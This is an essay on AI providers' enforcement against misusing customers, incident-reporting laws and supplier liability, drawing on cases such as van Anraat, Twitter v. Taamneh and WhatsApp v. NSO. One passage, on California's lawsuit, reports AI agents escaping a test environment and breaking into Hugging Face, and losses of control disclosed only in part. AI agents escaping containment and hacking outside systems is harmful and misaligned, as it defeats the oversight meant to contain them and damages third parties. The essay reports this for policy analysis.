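The share of successful appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more generous. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent person may also switch providers instead of appealing. Anthropic could estimate the error rate by having a second team review a random sample of all bans, including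 those that nobody appealed.

Even less information is available about referrals to the police. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 government requests for account information other than the content of conversations, 62 of 75 requests for content, and one of ten emergency requests. These figures cover only requests from authorities, so they do not show how often OpenAI went to the police on its own initiative, which was the decision at issue in Tumbler Ridge.

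The companies leave themselves wide discretion over whether to refer violations to the authorities. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies*, which covers the terms as of April 2026, OpenAI may report violations to law enforcement if it chooses. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence from the cases in its September report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". If the companies published the number of referrals by type of harm, outsiders could see how they use that discretion without seeing anybody's conversations.

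Providers could also publish how many inquiries they opened, how long a decision typically took after the first alert, how many business customers they penalised, and how many cases had been open for more than 90 days. The public cannot work out an AI provider's backlog, whereas GAO could work out the State Department's from one badly kept list.

### What the law requires companies to report

Some reporting is compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice suggests how to comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

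| Rule | Main triggers | Deadline | Does it cover misuse by a customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The model contributed to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if it causes one of these harms |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage; also injuries after a theft of model weights, and certain losses of control over a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | Only in extreme cases |
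| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Only in extreme cases |

SB 53 also limits which causes of a catastrophe count. If a customer killed a hundred people with a biological weapon built with a model's expert help, that would count. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance far exceeded the damage threshold, but a similar theft would not count if people directed the AI throughout.

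The EU rules cover more ordinary misuse. If a stalker in France used a model to find a woman and killed her, the provider would have to report the death once it learned its model was involved. But the reporting duty would probably not have applied to the Malian surveillance platform, because EU law does not govern how Mali's intelligence service treats people in Mali.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, even if all of them had applied in Canada then, because nobody had yet been hurt. They exist mainly to help governments learn from accidents and catastrophes. A government that wants earlier warnings about dangerous customers would need a separate law, and would have to decide how much private conversation companies should pass on.

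### Who investigates a paying customer?

A provider that investigates a large customer may put its own revenue at risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate in Anthropic's filing for a public share offering that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth.

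Anthropic deserves credit for making the estimate and disclosing it. Some of the money may have come from fairly harmless breaches, such as ordinary office work in an unsupported country. Still, the figure shows that strict enforcement would cost the company a noticeable share of its income. The $46 billion of sales and the alliances behind them gave State Department officials a similar reason for leniency, although the officials earned no commission.

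A provider can reduce the conflict of interest by keeping investigators independent of the sales department and never tying their pay to revenue. To avoid gaining from a slow investigation, it could also give up whatever it earned from a customer between the first credible warning and the ban, perhaps by paying it to the victims.

Outside auditors could also help, and six US companies have promised to hire them by 31 December 2026. An audit of model safety alone would not address the conflict over customers, so the auditors should also examine how each company enforces its rules against its customers.

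The work would be manageable. Suppose a provider wrongly dropped 5 per cent of its closed cases against large customers. An auditor who reread 60 of those closed cases, chosen at random, would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was wrongly dropped. The auditor should also compare how the provider treated large and small customers accused of similar things, because leniency towards the large ones would be the clearest sign that money had influenced its decisions. Investigators would need to keep enough evidence for both checks, and the auditor would need permission to read it under strict confidentiality.

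An auditor chosen and paid by the company also has a reason to be lenient, since it will want to be hired again. GAO does not have this problem because it works for Congress, not the State Department. A regulator could choose the auditors or require companies to change them every few years. The audits should also produce a public summary listing each recommendation and whether the company has carried it out. GAO publishes such a list for the State Department, which is how outsiders know that all six recommendations from 2025 are still open.

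## Legal liability once harm is done

Closing a customer's account doesn't help people the customer has already hurt. A victim has to sue to get compensation, and a prosecutor has to bring charges if the supplier is to be punished. Convicting a supplier of complicity usually requires proof of what it knew or intended. A civil claim for negligence or a defective product doesn't require that proof, but the victim must still connect the supplier's conduct to the injury. Courts have considered both criminal and civil cases against suppliers of weapons and spyware, and are only beginning to consider them against AI companies.

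### Frans van Anraat and the mustard gas

In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing. Van Anraat said he thought Iraq wanted it for that purpose. Iraq made it into mustard gas, which it used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. A court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months because the case had taken too long.

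Under Dutch law, people act intentionally if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of the result, so prosecutors did not have to show that van Anraat wanted anyone gassed. The judges found that he knew what the chemical was for and kept delivering it. But they acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove he knew that the regime meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

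The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a stricter standard, under which a helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Van Anraat's purpose was to make money, so he might have gone free under a strict reading of those words. The difference matters for AI providers, who seldom want their customers to commit crimes but may learn that one of them is doing so. A provider that knows only that some of its customers must be criminals is in a very different position from van Anraat. Its position would be much closer to his if it read a report from its own investigators that a ministry was using its model to pick torture victims, and then renewed the ministry's contract.

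### What American courts require of a supplier

On 1 January 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that covers anyone who aids a terrorist attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had known for years that the group recruited on their platforms and had done too little to remove it.

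The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), holding that a helper is liable only if it consciously and culpably takes part in the wrong. The companies had treated the terrorists much like their other users, and nothing tied the companies to this particular attack. The court left open the possibility of liability for suppliers that behave unusually, citing a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor more morphine by post than any honest practice could need. The court had upheld that company's conspiracy conviction in 1943.

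Mexico made a similar argument against seven American gun manufacturers and a wholesaler. It said they knew that some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the court, again unanimous, rejected the argument. Mexico had not identified a particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had assisted, and most of them sold to wholesalers, who supplied both honest and dishonest dealers. The court treated the failure to police the dealers as indifference rather than assistance.

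An AI provider that serves all customers on the same standard terms can rely on both rulings. The rulings protect the provider less if its engineers adapt the model to one customer's criminal project, or if it keeps serving a customer after receiving evidence of a specific crime. Even then, a plaintiff would need to show that the provider took part in the wrongdoing, and laziness alone usually doesn't count as taking part.

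### The gun makers' shield

Those rulings are about aiding and abetting, so a careless supplier could still face an ordinary negligence claim. But the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most civil suits against firearms makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Congress passed it in 2005 after a wave of lawsuits by American cities. Three of its exceptions have fairly close counterparts in AI.

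| Exception | Example with guns | Comparable conduct by an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent entrustment | A dealer sells to a man who has just threatened his wife | A provider keeps serving a customer after a credible report of stalking |
| Knowing breach of a law on sales or marketing | A dealer helps a buyer lie on a form | A provider advertises checks for misuse that it does not carry out |
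| A defect in a product that someone used as intended | A rifle explodes at a shooting range | A chatbot gives a patient a dangerous dose |

Mexico relied on the exception for knowing breaches and failed. But when families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 relied on the same exception, Connecticut's highest court let them argue that Remington's rifle advertising broke a state law on unfair trade. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

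AI companies have no federal liability shield like the gun industry's. Hilbert describes American courts as working out AI liability without unifying federal legislation. If Congress passed such a shield for AI, the exception for negligent entrustment would matter most, because a provider that hosts its model, unlike a gun dealer, can still cut off a customer after the sale.

### WhatsApp against NSO Group

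NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that lets a government read what is on a phone and switch on its microphone. In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO for sending Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones. NSO replied that its government customers, not NSO, ran the software against their targets.

NSO argued that its customers' status gave it the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to revive it in 2023 (Lubin, 2025, *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*). The immunity law covers foreign states and bodies such as state-run banks. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judges refused to extend it to a private firm working for a state.

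NSO also argued that its customers, not NSO, had obtained the information from the phones. Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024). The federal anti-hacking law also makes conspirators liable, so NSO could not avoid liability by leaving the operation to its customers. NSO itself must have taken WhatsApp's program apart to build a modified version, which WhatsApp's terms forbid, and it redesigned Pegasus after WhatsApp fixed the weakness Pegasus had exploited. Hamilton found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract.

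NSO damaged its own case by holding back evidence. The court had ordered it to produce the Pegasus source code, but it offered only part of the code, which could be viewed only by Israeli citizens in Israel. As a sanction, Hamilton treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California. Lubin thinks this limits the precedent, because a company that obeyed such orders could still contest the point. Hamilton also didn't need to decide whether a company like WhatsApp can sue over information taken only from its users' phones, because NSO had drawn some of its information through WhatsApp's servers.

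In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 for its costs and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, 376 times as much. Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the costs because she did not have enough basis to call NSO's behaviour "particularly egregious", Courthouse News reports. The final judgment was for $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That is about $3,200 for each phone, and it all goes to WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta.

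The injunction may hurt NSO more than the damages do. Hamilton's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred NSO from reverse-engineering WhatsApp or opening accounts on it, and required it to delete the related code. NSO had warned that an injunction could put it out of business. But the order does not bind the foreign governments that use Pegasus, because WhatsApp had not sued them.

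NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction, and Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, a page about a brief the institute filed in May 2026, lists the briefing as ongoing. In June, The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reported that Meta was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Hamilton refused in October. WhatsApp's only evidence was a statement from an investigator who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. WhatsApp had withheld the details of his method for fear of helping spyware companies avoid detection. An AI provider that took a customer to court for misuse would face the same difficult choice about revealing how its classifiers work.

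WhatsApp also had advantages that most victims lack, including a rich parent company and servers in California. Journalists in El Salvador sued NSO over Pegasus infections of their iPhones, and in March 2024 a judge dismissed the case, ruling that San Francisco was an inconvenient place to hear it. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit revives El Salvador journalists’ suit against Israeli spyware firm* (2025) reports that a divided appeals court sent the case back for him to reconsider.

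The ruling against NSO would be hard to extend to the maker of a general-purpose model. When a lawyer asked NSO's head of research whether the company still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security, he answered, "this is our business". A court can infer much more about a supplier's intentions from a product built to get around another company's security than from a model used mostly to write emails.

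### Duties under the EU's AI Act

European law relies less on the supplier's state of mind. The AI Act gives each company in the chain duties. In the earlier example, the firm that built the investigative search tool is the provider of an AI system under the Act's wider definition of "provider", and the security consultancy that used the tool to track a journalist is the deployer.

| Role under the Act | Main duties | Start date |
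|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform the firms that build on it; for the most powerful models, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse; build in logging and human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

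The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for many uses. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU postponed them and that the new date depends on the type of system. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has the later date.

Under Article 25, a company can take over a provider's duties without having built anything if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agency that adapted the search tool to rank job applicants would probably become a provider. The original firm would then have to give the agency the information it needed, unless the firm had clearly ruled out turning its tool into a high-risk system. This gives suppliers a good reason to write precise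 limits on use.

Tracking a journalist for a private client is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the search firm and the consultancy would have none of the high-risk duties, even after 2027. This serious gap arises because the Act regulates systems mainly by their intended purpose, and few companies would market a tool for stalking. The Act also gives victims no right to damages. The journalist could complain to a national authority, but any fine would go to the state.

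### The revised Product Liability Directive

Compensation comes from other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness.

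A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. Foreseeable use might include some misuse. If everyone in the industry knows that stalkers use people-search tools, a court could find such a tool defective because it has no check on repeated searches for one private person. But the manufacturer would reply that its tool had worked perfectly, and the courts may take years to settle the question.

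The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Loss of privacy alone is not covered. If the journalist merely discovered that someone had been following her, she would have no claim under the directive unless the fear made her ill.

The directive deals well with long supply chains. The search firm would be liable for the whole tool, and the model's maker would also be liable if a defect in the model had contributed to the harm. Each could owe the victim the full amount, and a criminal's involvement would not reduce what either owed. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Free and open-source software is exempt if its publisher supplied it outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds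 such a model into a commercial product is liable for it.

### Negligence and product claims in the United States

In the United States, a victim would usually sue for negligence. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused her injury. The duty is often the hardest part to prove, because people generally don't have to protect strangers from crimes committed by others.

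The most useful precedent for the search tool is a 2003 decision by the New Hampshire Supreme Court. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online information broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. He went there and shot her dead, and her mother sued the broker. The court held that a broker who sells information about a person must take reasonable care not to expose that person to harm, because stalking is a foreseeable result. The ruling binds only New Hampshire's courts, but its reasoning fits the search firm closely. It fits the model's provider less well, since the provider never dealt with the consultancy and did not sell anyone's address.

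Victims can also claim that a product had a dangerous design or lacked a warning. Claiming that a warning was missing is reasonable when a chatbot harms the person using it, but nearly useless when someone misuses the chatbot to harm another person, because a warning on the screen won't deter a stalker.

Most of the important rulings so far do not involve misuse. Hilbert discusses one case in which a jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" over features of Instagram and YouTube that harmed a young user. The judge had let the case proceed because the law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's posts does not cover the platforms' own design decisions. In another case, over a 14-year-old's suicide, a judge treated a Character.AI chatbot as a product and declined, at that early stage, to treat its output as protected speech.

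According to Blycha and colleagues, the 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed a claim that Workday, which sold AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. Allowing a claim to proceed does not establish liability, so Hilbert seems to overstate the ruling by writing that the court held a company liable for the screening.

These decisions make it harder for AI companies to argue that software is not a product or that everything a model writes is free speech. But in the cases about users, the company's product harmed the victim directly, without a criminal involved. A judge could accept this reasoning and still find that an AI provider owed nothing to a journalist whom someone else had chosen to track.

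Legislators have made similar distinctions. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. They can still blame another person, as a provider would in a misuse case. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would let victims sue developers over defective AI products, and would treat deployers as developers if they substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Under that rule, the consultancy would be liable for the searches, but the search firm's failure to notice them would matter only if a court considered it a defect in the tool.

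### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had put speed and profit before safety and falsely told users that ChatGPT was safe. Eight more states sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Much of Florida's complaint concerns harm to users, such as self-harm and addiction. It also alleges that ChatGPT encourages violence. That allegation is closer to misuse, because a user who attacks somebody has chosen to do so.

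California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, involves no misuse by a customer. OpenAI built the models and was running them itself, so there is nobody else to share the responsibility. During an OpenAI test in July, AI agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

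The penalties California is seeking are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though another way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and orders to change how OpenAI works, which could cost far more.

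Both states rely on laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Other states could use similar laws against a provider that promised to look for misuse and didn't, without having to prove that keeping the promise would have stopped a particular stalker. These suits are therefore a practical way to enforce safety promises, though they do little to compensate individual victims.

### The journalist goes to court

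Suppose someone used the consultancy's file to find the journalist outside her gym and broke her arm. She could try to sue every company in the chain.

| | The consultancy | The search firm | The model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best claim in the EU | Unlawful use of her personal data | Unlawful use of her data, or a defective product | A defective component |
| Best claim in the US | Invasion of privacy or stalking | Negligence | Negligence, if it had a specific warning |
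| Hardest point to prove | That the company was behind the searches, if it blames a rogue employee | That reasonable checks would have stopped them | That it owed her a duty, or that its model was defective |
| Who holds the evidence? | The consultancy, though the search firm's logs should show the searches | The search firm | The provider, if it stored the requests |
| Could it pay? | Perhaps not | Up to its assets and insurance | Yes |

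In the EU, data protection law would help her most. If she asked the search firm who received her data, it would probably have to name the recipients, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that people are normally entitled to those names. She could claim for distress as well as for the broken arm. A company that unlawfully used her data would have to prove that it was not responsible for the damage, and companies involved in the same processing could each owe her the full amount. The model's provider would usually be less likely to be liable, because a company that handles data on a customer's behalf is liable only if it breaks its own duties or departs from the customer's instructions.

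In the United States, she might not know at first whom to sue. She could file a case against an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the search firm to identify its customer. If nobody had attacked her, many American courts would reject a negligence claim based on fear alone. If an attack had broken her arm, she would have a reasonable case against the search firm, at least where judges followed New Hampshire's approach. A claim that the provider had aided the attack would almost certainly fail under *Taamneh*, unless the provider had known about the consultancy's plans and helped with them.

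Either way, the plaintiff depends on other people's records. The court could punish NSO for withholding code because everyone knew the code existed. But a search firm that never kept logs has nothing to withhold, and neither does a provider that has agreed not to store its customers' requests. Businesses with honest reasons for deleting data should not be penalized for every gap in their records, but the current rules can leave a careless firm better off than a careful one, because the careful firm's logs may prove the case against it.

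### Testing the proposals on her case

Some reformers would make companies disprove fault. The European Commission's AI liability directive, proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025, would sometimes have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI produced. This would have helped the journalist little. Nobody doubts that the tool produced her address, but she can't easily show that the search firm failed to check its client. A narrower rule would help her more. If a firm sells searches about private individuals and can't produce a log of them, the court should presume that it did not check its client, and let the firm prove otherwise. Applying that presumption to the provider before anyone had complained to it would be unfair, because the provider would then have to defend its conduct over every customer of every product built on its model.

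Proving fault does not get a claimant compensated if the company at fault cannot pay. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. To take invented figures, suppose a court did something similar, set her damages at $400,000, and assigned 70 per cent of the fault to the consultancy, 25 per cent to the search firm and 5 per cent to the provider. The consultancy has $50,000 and the search firm has $100,000.

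| Rule | Consultancy pays | Search firm pays | Provider pays | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | $50,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| The same, with the search firm insured for $500,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| Joint liability | $50,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint liability, with the search firm insured for $500,000 | $50,000 | $292,000 | $58,000 | $400,000 |

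Joint liability, under which each company can owe the whole sum, is the only rule here that compensates her fully. But without insurance, the provider pays more than 60 per cent of the damages though it bears only 5 per cent of the fault. That is hard to justify if its only mistake was a slow reply to an email, but easier to accept if it supplied the firm despite having good reason to know that the firm could not pay for the harm its tool might do.

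Insurance alone makes no difference in this example. Liability policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so they would not cover the consultancy. The search firm could already pay its own share without insurance. Combined with joint liability, insurance moves most of the bill from the provider to the search firm's insurer. In the last row, the search firm and the provider split the amount the consultancy can't pay, each in proportion to its fault. A sensible rule for a tool like this would therefore require the firm that sells it to carry insurance, and make that firm jointly liable with its clients. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would hold back the use of AI agents if companies had no way of managing or insuring the risk. That concern applies here, because an insurer may not know how to price a risk with so little history.

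Hilbert suggests borrowing from environmental and vaccine law. American law on toxic waste can make one polluter pay to clean up an entire site, another form of joint liability. The American vaccine scheme pays injured people from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. Such a fund could compensate the journalist even if every company in the chain had gone bankrupt or nobody could identify the client. But it would spread the cost over careful and careless companies alike, so it should recover what it can from whoever was at fault.

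Unlike most of these proposals, a safe harbour shields a company from liability if it has taken certain precautions, so its value depends on what those precautions are. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would protect AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish technical documentation about their models. This documentation may help a doctor who wants to know when a model makes mistakes, but it would not have helped the journalist, because it would not have revealed what the consultancy was doing.

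A better safe harbour for misuse would protect a provider that required its business customers to keep logs, answered complaints promptly and preserved the evidence once warned. American copyright law already protects websites that remove infringing material after a proper notice. People sometimes send false notices to silence critics, however, so an accused customer would need a chance to reply. The provider should lose its protection if it ignores a credible complaint. If the journalist complained to the provider after the first week and it did nothing, it should be liable for the searches that followed.
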